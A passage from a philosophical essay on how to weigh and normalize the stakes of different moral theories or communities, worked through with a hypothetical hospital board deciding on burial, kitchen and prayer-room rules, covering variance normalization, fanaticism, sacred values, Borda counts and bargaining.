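$$\Pr(\text{decisive}) \times \Delta \approx f(0)\,\varepsilon\,\Delta^2$$

The average of $\Delta^2$ over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so giving every party the same expected benefit leads to variance normalization, and rule X fails.

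Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this version because it counts both the likelihood and the value of success. It gives a better reason for squaring than the geometric argument does, since $\Delta$ appears once in the probability and once in the benefit. But the argument is partly circular. A's benefit is measured in A's normalized units and B's in B's, so the two are equal only if the formula has already made those units comparable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid contradiction by requiring the same normalization for choosing an option and for measuring the benefit, and they prove that only variance normalization meets this requirement. This makes the method self-consistent, but it doesn't show that a normalized unit is worth the same to A as to B. Comparing chances of being decisive requires no such assumption, which is an advantage of mean absolute difference that they don't consider.

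The article concludes that variance normalization is the best statistical method because it is the only one that both arguments support. In their book, MacAskill and colleagues make the stronger claim that only variance normalization gives theories equal say under either precise definition of "equal say". The article's results don't support this stronger claim, because other reasonable assumptions lead to normalizing by range, mean absolute deviation or mean absolute difference.

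### Dividing the agenda

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* is less favourable about the same project. It reports finding no formula that was clearly better than the others in every way, and that range, "simplistic though it is", had the best formal properties. One of these properties concerns choices that differ only in ways nobody cares about.

Suppose the board votes on rule X twice, once for deaths on odd dates and once for deaths on even dates, with half of each community's gain or loss at stake in each vote. A's range is still 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, so under range normalization the combined score is still +0.38. But A's standard deviation falls from 2.5 to 1.77, so its combined support for the two halves rises from 2.00 to 2.83. The opposition from B and C grows much less, to 2.34 in total. Rule X, which failed at −0.11, now passes at +0.49.

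Listing the same option several times can have a similar effect. If the board can choose among three versions of X that differ only in which door the hearse uses, 12 of the 16 packages include some version of X. This changes the standard deviations, and X passes at +0.09. Range is again unaffected, because duplicates don't change the value of the best or worst option.

MacAskill and colleagues deal with duplicates by giving each option a measure, the share of the possibilities it represents. The three versions of X would together get the same share as a single version, which restores the score of −0.11. The board could also combine votes that no community distinguishes. This works for odd and even dates, but not if A slightly prefers one of them. Combining the votes would then ignore that preference, while keeping them separate would increase A's influence over burial by about 40%. A board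 that uses variance normalization should therefore settle its list of separate votes before it sees the communities' figures.

Another problem arises when a board makes several choices in a row. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that variance normalization and several other methods can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory involved. This can't happen if the scales and weights stay the same and each choice maximizes the total, because a series that was worse according to every theory would have a lower total. This is a reason to calculate the scales once instead of for each vote.

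### From theories to communities

Both mathematical arguments concern one person who divides her credence among moral theories, but the abstract of the published article claims equal say for "all individuals or theories". The argument from distance extends more easily to groups because it uses only the figures and the probabilities of the options. A person weighing theories can use her own probabilities, but three communities may disagree about which packages are likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues correctly reply that any method of combining the preferences of people with different beliefs has to use a single set of probabilities, but someone on the hospital board still has to choose them.

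The argument from voting power is harder to transfer. It assumes that a party adds a very small weight to a decision without knowing what the others want. This may fairly describe communities that have to agree on a formula before they know what they will vote on, but it doesn't describe a hospital where three communities with known positions each have a third of the weight.

The board can see the difference by leaving out each community's figures in turn. Under variance normalization, leaving out A changes nothing, so X still fails and the other two rules still pass. Without B, the board would adopt X and reject the meat-free kitchen, and without C it would adopt X. Under range normalization, X fails without A and the kitchen rule fails without B, but leaving out C changes nothing. Neither formula gives the communities equal influence over these three votes. Equal say means equal influence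 on average across many possible agendas and opponents, so a community that faces the same majority every year may never have it in practice.

Communities can also change their figures once they know the formula. MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories can't lie about their values, and Leicht uses this to defend the fixed-sum rule against the charge that it encourages tactical voting. The hospital can't rely on that defence, because its figures come from people who want to win.

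Variance normalization is still a reasonable default for a board that expects to make many decisions and chooses its method before it knows the agenda. It gives a community with one concern more strength on that issue than a community with several concerns, though not as much as range normalization does, and the voting-power argument offers some reason for that compromise. The argument is too weak to settle rule X, because mean absolute difference has nearly the same justification and gives the opposite answer.

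## Choosing the decisions over which stakes are averaged

All six formulas measure how widely a community's utilities vary over some set of options. So far that set has been the eight packages the hospital can make from its three rules. The board could have used a smaller set or a much larger one, and whether rule X is adopted depends on this choice as much as on the formula.

### Broad and narrow normalization

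*Narrow normalization* rescales each party's utilities for every decision, using only the options available in that decision. *Broad normalization* sets each party's scale once, over all the decisions it might face. Both terms come from Amartya Sen. Lockhart's rule was narrow because it equalized the parties' best and worst options within each situation. A board that calculates its scales over all three rules and then applies them to each vote is normalizing broadly.

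Suppose the board instead normalizes narrowly and votes on rule X alone, with two options: adopt X or leave things as they are. Dividing each community's figure by the gap between its two options turns A's +5 into +1, B's −2 into −1 and C's −4 into −1, so X loses two to one. It would lose by the same margin if A had written +5,000. All six statistics give this result, because with two options each is a fixed multiple of the gap. In a yes-or-no vote, every narrow method therefore only counts the parties on each side, or adds up their weights if those differ. The kitchen rule ends in a tie between B and C.

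That erases the differences in stakes that the board collected the figures to measure. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord make this their main objection to narrow methods. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for utilitarianism and a grave one for Kantianism, and a narrow method cannot reflect that difference.

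Two of the three authors later tentatively took the opposite view. In their book, MacAskill and colleagues prefer narrow methods, partly because people can use them, whereas few people could say where an option ranks among everything they might ever choose. They also think the objection about stakes loses its force when theories are incomparable, because there is then no fact about whether a decision has higher stakes under one theory than under another.

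This reply leaves out comparisons within a single party. B's gain from the kitchen rule is twice its loss from rule X, whether or not anyone can compare B with C. A narrow method discards this information as well. The practical objection is also weaker for a board than for a person whose life is open-ended, because a hospital can list the matters it expects to decide.

### Going round in circles

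Narrow methods can also contradict themselves from one vote to the next. Suppose the hospital has a spare room, which could become a washing room for the dead, a meat-free kitchenette or a room for vigils. The board has already put the communities' figures on fixed scales:

| Use of the room | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing room | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Kitchenette | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
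| Vigil room | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

With these scales, the washing room ranks first, the vigil room second and the kitchenette third, whichever two the board compares. If the board renormalizes for each pair, the results form a cycle. The washing room beats the kitchenette with the support of A and C, the kitchenette beats the vigil room with the support of A and B, and the vigil room beats the washing room with the support of B and C. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use three theories with credences of 40%, 30% and 30% to prove that every narrow statistical method can produce such a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox of majority voting, and it arises here because these methods reduce each pairwise comparison to a vote.

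Whoever arranges the votes can then choose the outcome. If the board votes on two uses for the room and then votes between the winner and the third use, the third use always wins.

Putting all three options to a single vote doesn't solve the problem, because removing a losing option can change the winner. Narrow range and narrow variance normalization both select the vigil room from the three. But if the hospital then finds it can't plumb in a washing room, and the board renormalizes over the remaining two options, the kitchenette wins. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objected to Lockhart's rule on the same ground, that it makes the ranking of two actions depend on which others are available.

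MacAskill and colleagues accept that their narrow method has this defect, but are unsure how serious it is. The usual worry about cyclical preferences is the *money pump*, in which someone pays a little for each swap and ends up where she started, only poorer. MacAskill and colleagues cite Arif Ahmed's argument that people whose preferences cycle across decisions aren't really exploitable in this way. Gustafsson replies that Ahmed's argument fails given even minimal reasoning backwards from the last choice to the first. For a hospital, the chairman's power over the order of votes is probably a more pressing concern than money pumps.

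Gustafsson's own example of a series of choices that is worse by every theory's standards does not involve a cycle. Someone divides her credence equally between two theories and knows that a new paper will soon make one of them more credible. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the more credible theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. A narrow method treats the theories' opposing preferences as equally strong, so she follows the more credible theory. If the paper raises her credence in it to 60%, this policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whichever theory is true. Always taking the other option is worth 4.

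The same thing can happen to the hospital over three votes. Suppose each proposal would make two communities gain 1 and the third lose 3, and each community is the loser once. A narrow method passes all three proposals by two to one, leaving every community 1 worse off than if the board had rejected them all. With fixed scales, each proposal scores 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 and fails. This is a strong reason for the board to prefer broad normalization.

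### A fourth vote

Broad normalization requires a list of decisions, and the list affects the result. Suppose the board learns that it will also have to vote on allowing incense in the wards. B would gain 3 and C would lose 3, while A is indifferent. Under variance normalization, B's scale rises from 2.69 to 3.08 and C's from 2.92 to 3.28, because each now has more at stake elsewhere. A's scale remains 2.5. The score for rule X is now

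$$\frac{5}{2.5} - \frac{2}{3.08} - \frac{4}{3.28} = +0.13$$

where before it was −0.11. The board now adopts the rule, although nobody has changed their mind about the dead. Range normalization responds to the new vote too, raising the score for X from +0.38 to +0.53.

A community therefore has more influence on the issue it cares about when the list includes disputes between the other communities, and less when the list includes more decisions that matter to it. If the fourth vote had been on something worth +5 to A and nothing to B or C, the score for X would have fallen to −0.70.

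Even within a single decision, adding an option that no theory would choose can change the outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman tested a software agent that must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. Utilitarianism favours diverting it and deontology favours doing nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action, which scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Neither theory selects it, but it widens the range of utilitarian scores far more than the range of deontological ones, so the agent does nothing in many cases where it used to divert the trolley. With five people on the track and the scales set using only this choice, utilitarianism would need a credence of about 89% to prevail, compared with 50% without the doomsday action.

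Splitting an issue into several votes also changes the list. Splitting the burial vote by date helped A. If the board splits the kitchen rule into one vote on lunches and one on dinners, with half the stakes in each, the score for X falls from −0.11 to −0.35. A gain of $g$ adds $g^2$ to the sum of squares when the issue is whole, but only $2(g/2)^2 = g^2/2$ when it is split in two. Communities with a stake in the split issue therefore get a smaller scale, which gives them more weight on every other issue.

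The board can avoid this by setting the scales over whole subjects, such as care of the dead or food, and applying them to every vote within that subject. The two burial votes would then add up to −0.11, the same as the single vote.

### How likely is each decision?

The incense calculation assumed that all four votes were equally likely. In general, a broad method needs a measure, like the one that dealt with duplicate options, to determine how much each possible decision counts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose averaging the variance across all the sets of options a person might face, weighted by the probability of facing them. For separate yes-or-no votes this gives

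$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_k p_k\, g_{ik}^2}$$

where $g_{ik}$ is what community $i$ would gain or lose from rule $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability of a vote on it. If all the votes are equally likely, the results are the same as for packages, apart from a factor that all the communities share.

Whether Rule X passes can depend on how likely each vote is. It passes if a vote on incense is more than about 42% as likely as each of the other three votes, and fails below that. Suppose two board members agree about everything else, but the first thinks the incense vote is half as likely as each of the others and the second thinks it is a third as likely. They would vote differently on the burial of the dead.

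Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using a person's *fundamental prior*, the probabilities she would assign before taking any evidence into account. They avoid her current probabilities because these change as she makes decisions and learns about the world. Her scales would then change too, and she might have to choose an option while knowing that she would later wish she had chosen another. Some philosophers think the fundamental prior is simply a fact about her psychology and others think reason constrains what it may be, but on both views it never changes.

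Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone ought to do now depends on priors she had in the past. He also agrees with Marcus Pivato's complaint that the proposal's defenders give no justification for the measure except that their method needs one.

A more basic difficulty for communities is that A, B and C have no common mind to hold a prior, and a prior that ignored all evidence would not even include the fact that hospitals have kitchens. The board therefore needs a public procedure for choosing the probabilities. Whoever controls that procedure can influence the result, much as whoever selects the prompts can influence a comparison of a language model's answers.

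### Four ways to make the list

The board could draw on past disputes, forecast future decisions, let each community nominate issues, or give each community an equal share of the list. The table applies variance normalization to one example of each method. The third column divides A's support for rule X by the combined opposition of B and C, so the rule passes if the result is above 1.

| Source of the list | Example | Support ÷ opposition |
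|---|---|---|
| Past disputes | Kitchen and prayer room each came up twice as often as burial | 1.21 |
| Expected decisions | Burial will come up twice as often as either of the others | 0.77 |
| Nominations | A and C nominate burial, B nominates the kitchen | 0.80 |
| Equal shares | Burial for A; kitchen and incense for B; prayer room for C | 0.92 |

If the list consists of past disputes, anyone can check it against the minutes. But B and C then lose strength on burial because they spent years arguing about food, even if they have since settled the argument. Communities with new concerns gain strength. A community that has just arrived may have had no stake in any recorded dispute, so its scale is zero and the formula divides by it. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this in their software by adding 0.000001 to each theory's variance. This is harmless for a theory that is indifferent to everything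 the agent meets, but a newcomer's first +5 would count as 5,000. Any list must therefore include, for each community, at least one decision it cares about.

A forecast comes closest to what equal say is meant to achieve, because it covers the decisions over which the communities will actually share influence. Ecoffet and Lehman use this approach, calculating the variance of each theory's scores across the actions available in a situation, then averaging it over the situations the agent will meet under its own policy. The method is slightly circular because the policy and the scales depend on each other. Both stabilized in their experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman also constructed a case in which the two never would. A hospital faces a small version of this problem if it adopts a meat-free kitchen, because it will then have fewer votes about meat.

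Averaging stakes over forecast votes favours communities whose main concern seldom comes up. If votes on burial were a tenth as likely as votes on the kitchen or the prayer room, A's support would be 2.4 times the opposition. The aim of giving each community an equal say can justify this, since A would have no use for its influence in the other votes. But using forecasts also gives each community a reason to predict that the others will quarrel often.

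If communities nominate the decisions, those that honestly name their own greatest concerns would lose to those that name other communities' concerns, even though nominations seem the most democratic method. In the table's example, the board lists burial once although two communities nominated it. A could have left burial to C and nominated incense instead, which would have raised the ratio from 0.80 to 0.95. B and C could respond by nominating other things that matter to A.

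Equal shares stop a community from gaining by adding issues to the list. In the example, the kitchen and incense each get half of B's share, so adding incense is no longer enough to pass rule X. This helps communities with many concerns, because their disputes take up no more of the list than A's single issue does. But the board has to decide whose issue burial is, even though all three communities have a stake in it. And a community can still gain by splitting an issue. If A divides burial into two votes by date and each gets half of A's share, burial's contribution to A's variance falls to a quarter of what it was, and rule X passes easily.

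Of these options, a forecast of whole subjects is best for a hospital that expects to keep making decisions. Someone outside the three communities should draw it up before the board collects any figures, using past minutes as evidence of which subjects will come up rather than as the list itself. Where the communities dispute the forecast, the board can average their probabilities. It should then keep the scales for a fixed term, because a community that has just lost a vote can usually think of another subject that belonged on the list.

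## Handling sacred values, bare rankings and near-indifference

Every formula so far divides a community's figures by their spread. This fails if A's elders tell the board that nothing could make up for a late burial, if C's elders rank the packages but refuse to say how much better one is than another, or if a new community hardly cares about anything the hospital decides.

### Prohibitions that nothing can outweigh

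Suppose A's elders withdraw their +5 because their law forbids late burial, and no improvement to the kitchen or the chapel could justify one. Burial then has *lexical priority*, meaning that A compares options on burial first and uses everything else only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. No finite number can represent this, because a party with an interval scale would accept some tiny risk of a late burial for a large enough gain elsewhere, and A would accept none.

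The board could keep its sum by giving timely burial an infinite score. But A would then win every vote that affected burial, however small A's weight, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids lying absolutely. If he scores the lie at minus infinity on that theory, he has to let the ten people die, even if his credence in the theory were only one in a billion.

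If C's elders declare the vigil equally untouchable, rule X scores plus infinity for A and minus infinity for C, so the total is undefined.

Very large finite stakes have much the same effect. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a theory that permits a lie only for a benefit as great as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If a life has the same value on both theories, the score of a lie that saves $N$ lives is

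$$N - 0.000001 \times 10^{100} = N - 10^{94}$$

so she may not lie even to save everyone on Earth.

Jacob Ross, the philosopher who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting such conclusions or giving fanatical theories at most an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. They think dismissing a theory so completely is overconfident, since one can imagine evidence in its favour. A hospital board has even less reason to dismiss A this way, because A's weight reflects its members, who are still there when their elders make an extreme claim.

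### Limiting an unlimited claim

The simplest remedy is to cap what a community can gain or lose. But on the raw figures, rule X passes with any cap on A's gain above 6 and fails with any cap below it, so whoever chooses the cap decides the vote. MacAskill and colleagues mention another problem, which is that a cap on a community's total losses makes the value of an option depend on the past. If previous late burials had already brought A close to its cap, a hundred more would hardly count.

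Variance normalization makes the size of the cap almost irrelevant. When all votes are equally likely, a gain of $g$ from rule X counts as

$$\frac{2g}{\sqrt{g^2 + \sum_k g_k^2}}$$

where the $g_k$ are the community's gains and losses from the other rules. This never exceeds 2. A's gain already counts as 2.00 because A cares only about burial, so its elders would gain nothing by claiming infinite stakes.

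If A had other concerns, the claim would reduce its influence over them. Suppose A also valued the prayer room at +3. With burial at +5, the burial rule would count as 1.71 and the prayer room rule as 1.03. With burial at +500, they would count as 2.00 and 0.01, so A would have almost no influence over the prayer room.

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) look for a remedy for fanaticism when the theories' values already share a scale, which rules out normalization. In their example, a firefighting robot has time to reach only one of two rooms. One room contains a collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that the other contains four residents. Utilitarianism, with 99% credence, assigns −1 to going to the room that may contain four residents and −2 to going to the other. A deontological theory, with 1% credence, assigns −10,000 and −1,000.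 The credence-weighted totals are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes to the collapsed person, even though utilitarianism ranks the other room higher.

Szabo and colleagues call a method *k-fanatical* if, whatever theories and options one starts with, it is always possible to add theories with a combined credence of at most $k$ that determine the ranking by themselves. They prove that the weighted sum is fanatical for every $k$, however small, and so is the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum score. They propose two alternatives:

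- The *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a share $k$ of the credence at each end. It resists fanatical theories with a combined credence of up to $k$.
- The *highest median* chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted median score. It resists any fanatical group with less than half the credence.

The median is defined even when infinite scores leave the sum undefined. If A scores rule X at plus infinity, B at −2 and C at minus infinity, the median is −2 and the board rejects the rule. But the board would also reject the rule if A really had an enormous amount at stake and the others objected only slightly. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that a theory with more than half the credence always prevails under the median, however high the stakes are under other theories, and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise. The hospital has too few communities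 for this compromise to work. With three equal weights, trimming less than a third at each end removes no community, and trimming a third or more leaves only the median.

The board could instead treat a prohibition as a *side constraint* and remove every option that violates it before adding up the scores. International law treats torture this way, as Szabo and colleagues note. This works well for prohibitions that everyone accepts. If only A accepts the prohibition, a side constraint gives A a veto, which is as powerful as an infinite score. And if C has a constraint of its own, the two together may rule out every option.

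A narrower constraint can avoid the conflict. A's law concerns A's own dead, so if the mortuary can follow two timetables, it could release those bodies promptly without cutting short any of C's vigils. If it can't, the board could take burial out of the sum and hold a separate vote that counts only the communities' weights. A would lose that vote two to one, so its elders would do better to accept a finite scale than to insist on an infinite one.

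MacAskill and colleagues also point out that Doug may be unsure whether saving lives belongs on the same level as not lying or on a lower one. They calculate that he should lie if he gives the same-level view even 1/99 as much credence as he gives absolutism. The hospital board can reason in a similar way. A's elders can place burial above everything else in their own teaching, but that doesn't place it above the vigil in C's teaching. If both are on the highest level, the board still has to compare them.

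### What people do when offered a trade

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), as quoted in Bet On It's *Tetlock the Prophet*, defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance that precludes comparisons". Such values need not be religious; *Omission and Compromise* mentions flags and national holidays. The definition combines infinite stakes with a refusal to compare. The board needs to separate the two, because people can refuse to compare something without having infinite stakes in it.

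In two of their five studies, Tetlock and colleagues found that people responded with outrage to trading sacred values for money and tried to cleanse themselves morally. But *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept such a trade when someone describes it as routine or tragic. The description should not matter to someone with infinite stakes.

*Reframing Sacred Values* points out that early research often relied on American college students who had volunteered. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, instead surveyed people directly involved in a conflict: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All opposed the compromises in question, but some were absolutists, who rejected any trade however much their people would benefit. Among the settlers,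 46% were absolutists about giving up land, and among the students, 54% were absolutists about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the settlers' versions were:

- Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank.
- Israel would do the same, and the United States would pay it $1 billion a year for 100 years.
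- Israel would do the same, and the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return.

Material benefits such as the money reduced opposition among non-absolutists who were against the compromise, but increased anger and support for violent opposition among absolutists. Symbolic concessions by the other side cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by nearly half among absolutist students, and the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters among absolutist settlers. The concessions didn't seem to make participants more confident that the deals would succeed, so better prospects for peace don't explain the change.

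Atran reports in a Library of Social Science article (2018) that material offers can also backfire with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. But the studies measured what people said about hypothetical deals, not what they did.

Infinite stakes alone cannot explain these results. If land had lexical priority for the settlers, an offer of money would leave their opposition unchanged. Their opposition increased, which suggests that they objected to the offer itself because it treated the land as something for sale. They may also have regarded selling the land as worse than losing it, so the results don't rule out very high stakes. But the response to symbolic concessions suggests that people can weigh one sacred matter against another, and Ginges and colleagues deny that refusing to sell a value makes it infinite.

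Brain imaging offers some support for this interpretation. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes two studies in which people expressed their willingness to fight and die for various values. Brain regions associated with weighing pros and cons were less active for sacred values than for others. But the researchers selected participants for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to ordinary believers.

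Researchers may still be able to measure trade-offs indirectly. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate 256 possible peace deals, and found 55 that both groups preferred to the status quo. Popular elements included free movement, access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. These results are for whole groups and may conceal a minority that would reject every deal.

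The hospital board should therefore ask A's elders what they would want from C in return for a concession, or how they would compare a late burial with an interrupted vigil, rather than how large a donation would make up for a late burial. If the elders still refuse to give a figure, the board can estimate a finite one from other evidence, such as sacrifices A has made.

### Traditions that only rank

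Some traditions rank their priorities but don't specify how far apart they are. According to Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask whether, in his theory, the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help.

They recommend the *Borda count* for such cases. A party's Borda score for an option is the number of options the party ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. For each option, the board multiplies each party's score by that party's weight and adds up the results.

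Their example is a judge who can convict an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot, order a retrial or acquit him. She divides her credence among three theories:

| Credence | First (+2) | Second (0) | Third (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

The retrial scores 0.34 × 2 = 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60. Following the most probable theory would mean convicting him, which both other theories rank last.

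MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda count to methods that choose an option that beats every other in pairwise votes whenever one exists. They consider it essential that giving a party more weight never makes the outcome worse by that party's standards. The Borda count meets this condition, but the other methods can violate it. With those methods, B could lose a vote at the hospital because it had gained members.

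To combine rankings with figures, they tentatively propose treating Borda scores as utilities and giving them the same variance as the other parties' utilities. Suppose C's elders only rank the eight packages:

| Package | C's original figure | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 3 | +7 |
| No change | 0 | +4 |
| Y and Z | 0 | +4 |
| X and Z | −1 | +1 |
| Y | −3 | −1 |
| X | −4 | −4 |
| X, Y and Z | −4 | −4 |
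| X and Y | −7 | −7 |

The standard deviation of the Borda scores is 4.53. Adding X to Y and Z lowers C's score from +4 to −4, which counts as a loss of 8/4.53 = 1.77. With C's original figures, the loss was only 1.37. The net score for adding X therefore falls from −0.11 to

$$2.00 - 0.74 - 1.77 = -0.51$$

C's opposition has grown because of how many other packages C ranks between these two, not because C cares more about the vigil. MacAskill and colleagues don't claim that Borda scores measure strength of preference. The scores only give C a say, so the board should replace them if C later provides figures.

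The board should turn each ranking into scores and add everything up in one step. MacAskill and colleagues show why it shouldn't first add up the communities that have figures, turn the result into a ranking and then combine that with C's. Suppose a party with four ninths of the weight ranks three options P, Q and R, in that order. Two other parties have figures on a shared scale. One, with two ninths of the weight, gives P, Q and R scores of 20, 10 and 0, while the other, with three ninths, gives them 0, 10 and 20. Adding these two first produces the ranking R, Q, P with five ninths of the weight, so R wins. But if the party with two ninths had no weight, P would win by four to three. P is that party's favourite, so it would do better without a vote.

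When parties already share a unit, the board should rescale their figures together, because giving each party the same variance would erase the comparison between them. This would apply to B and C if they could compare their stakes through the relief of pain.

### Communities that hardly care

A ranking cannot show that a party finds all the options almost equally good, and normalization removes this information even when the party provides figures. Suppose a fourth community, D, joins the hospital with the same weight as the others. Its members would spend slightly less time at the mortuary desk under rule X, so D gains 0.1 from that rule. It is indifferent to everything else. Its standard deviation is 0.05, so its gain counts as 0.1/0.05 = 2.00, as much as A's concern for its dead. Rule X, which failed at −0.11, now passes at +1.89.

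The rule would still fail if D were completely indifferent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave an indifferent party's figures unchanged to avoid dividing by zero, and rightly note that the scale of those figures makes no difference. But D's influence jumps from zero to 2.00 as soon as its gain rises above zero, whether to 0.1 or 0.0001. The other formulas have the same jump, so a mistake on one questionnaire could determine how soon the hospital releases the dead.

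The tiny constant that Ecoffet and Lehman add to each variance hardly affects D, whose gain would still count as almost exactly 2.00. A larger minimum would help. The board could divide by

$$s_i' = \max(s_i,\, s_{\min})$$

so that a party's influence falls smoothly to zero as its stakes do. With a floor of 1, D's gain counts as only 0.10 and rule X fails at −0.01. A, B and C keep their old scales, which are all above 2.

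But the choice of floor can still decide a close vote. Rule X passes only if the floor is below about 0.87. Using a floor also assumes that a point is roughly as large for D as for the other communities. D could avoid the floor by writing 10 instead of 0.1, while a community that cares deeply but uses small numbers would lose influence.

A longer list of decisions avoids this assumption if it includes something that matters to D. Suppose the hospital also sets visiting hours, and a proposed change would be worth +5 to D and nothing to the others. D's scale rises to 2.50, so its gain from X counts as 0.04 and the rule fails at −0.07. This works whatever units D's values are in, because it depends only on how D's concerns compare with each other.

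If the hospital decides nothing that D cares about, the board could add a hypothetical decision to every community's list, such as closing its place of worship for a month. That would show how little the hospital's rules matter to D compared with its other concerns. The board would have to assume that the closure is about equally serious for each community, but that is easier to discuss with their members than the size of a point on a questionnaire. A floor is more useful as a safeguard against careless answers, and the board should set it low enough not to silence a community that is just cautious with numbers.

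## Reaching a decision without a common scale

So far the board has needed an exchange rate between one community's points and another's. Communities that bargain with each other don't need one, because each judges the trade on its own scale. If A offers to support the meat-free kitchen in return for B's support on burial, B only has to check whether the 4 points it would gain are more than the 2 it would give up.

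### Trading votes

Suppose the board decides each rule by majority vote, with one vote per community, and a tie leaves things as they are. Without deals, B and C defeat rule X, the kitchen rule ties because A is indifferent to it, and only the prayer room passes. A then offers to vote for the kitchen if B votes for X. With this deal, all three rules would pass. Compared with passing the prayer room alone, B would gain 2 and C would lose 7.

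C can make B a better offer by promising to support the kitchen if B keeps opposing X. B then gains 4 and C loses only 3. A gets nothing, although burial is the only thing it wanted from the hospital.

If the board is willing to toss a coin, A can try again by offering to vote with C against the kitchen in return for an even chance of X. But once the kitchen has been rejected, B and C both do better by voting X down.

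| Deal | Rules adopted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Z | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | X, Y and Z | 5 | 5 | −4 |
| B and C | Y and Z | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| A and C | Z, with a coin toss on X | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | Z | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each deal benefits both partners, yet after four deals the communities are back where they started, so the outcome depends on when the chairman ends the meeting.

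### The moral parliament

Majority rule also leaves community A with little to trade, because the other two communities can always outvote it. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a remedy for a similar problem, in which a person is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

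Bostrom added the condition that delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, though the parliament actually adopts whichever option gets the most votes. If the delegates knew this, a bloc with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else. Because they believe that every vote shifts the odds, even a large bloc has a reason to make concessions to a small one. No lottery takes place, so the person never ends up with an option that hardly any delegate supports.

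In Bostrom's example, someone gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. She would live mostly for herself but donate part of her income to reducing existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other issues to secure those donations.

Newberry and Ord call this system *proportional chances voting* and illustrate it with Kira, who is ordering dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and favour the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also count the welfare of pigs but not of clams, and favour linguine with clams. Ten count the welfare of all animals and favour lentil curry, and 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong. If everyone voted for a favourite, the pie could win with 40 votes. But most delegates badly want to avoid the pie and some want to avoid the clams, so they have reason to bargain. Newberry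 and Ord expect them to settle on the curry, which few rank first but nobody strongly opposes.

They see this readiness to compromise as an advantage over adding up scores. Suppose one option is worth 10 to one party and 0 to the other, a second option is worth the reverse, and a compromise is worth 4 to each. No choice of weights or scales gives the compromise the highest weighted sum. But this objection to sums is weaker than it seems, because a coin toss between the two extreme options is worth 5 to each party in expectation. Anyone who prefers the compromise must object to the coin toss for some reason.

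At the hospital, proportional chances would give A a vote it could trade. Suppose A votes to leave things as they are whenever it is indifferent. Without any deals, X and Y then each have a one-in-three chance, and the prayer room has a two-in-three chance. By switching its vote, A can make the prayer room certain, which is worth 1 point each to B and C, without losing anything itself. Under majority rule, the same vote was worth nothing to B and C because the prayer room passed anyway.

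But Bostrom's trick works only while the delegates are mistaken about how the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord can assume this mistake for imaginary delegates, but they admit that real ones would see through the trick. The hospital would have to actually draw lots, or ask an outsider to work out what the communities would have agreed to if it had drawn lots.

### The product of the gains

Neither vote trading nor the parliament determines exactly which deal the parties will reach. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that does. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their *fallback*, which is what each gets if no agreement is reached:

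$$\prod_i \big(u_i(x) - d_i\big)^{w_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is party $i$'s utility from the fallback and $w_i$ is its weight, which is 1 for each community in what follows.

Suppose that if the talks fail, the hospital adopts no rules, so every $d_i$ is 0. No fixed package then benefits all three communities, because A gains only from X, and every package containing X leaves C worse off than no change. The communities can still agree to adopt each rule with some probability. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the chances of the three rules, the product is

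$$5x\,\big(-2x + 4y + 3z\big)\,\big(-4x - 3y + 3z\big)$$

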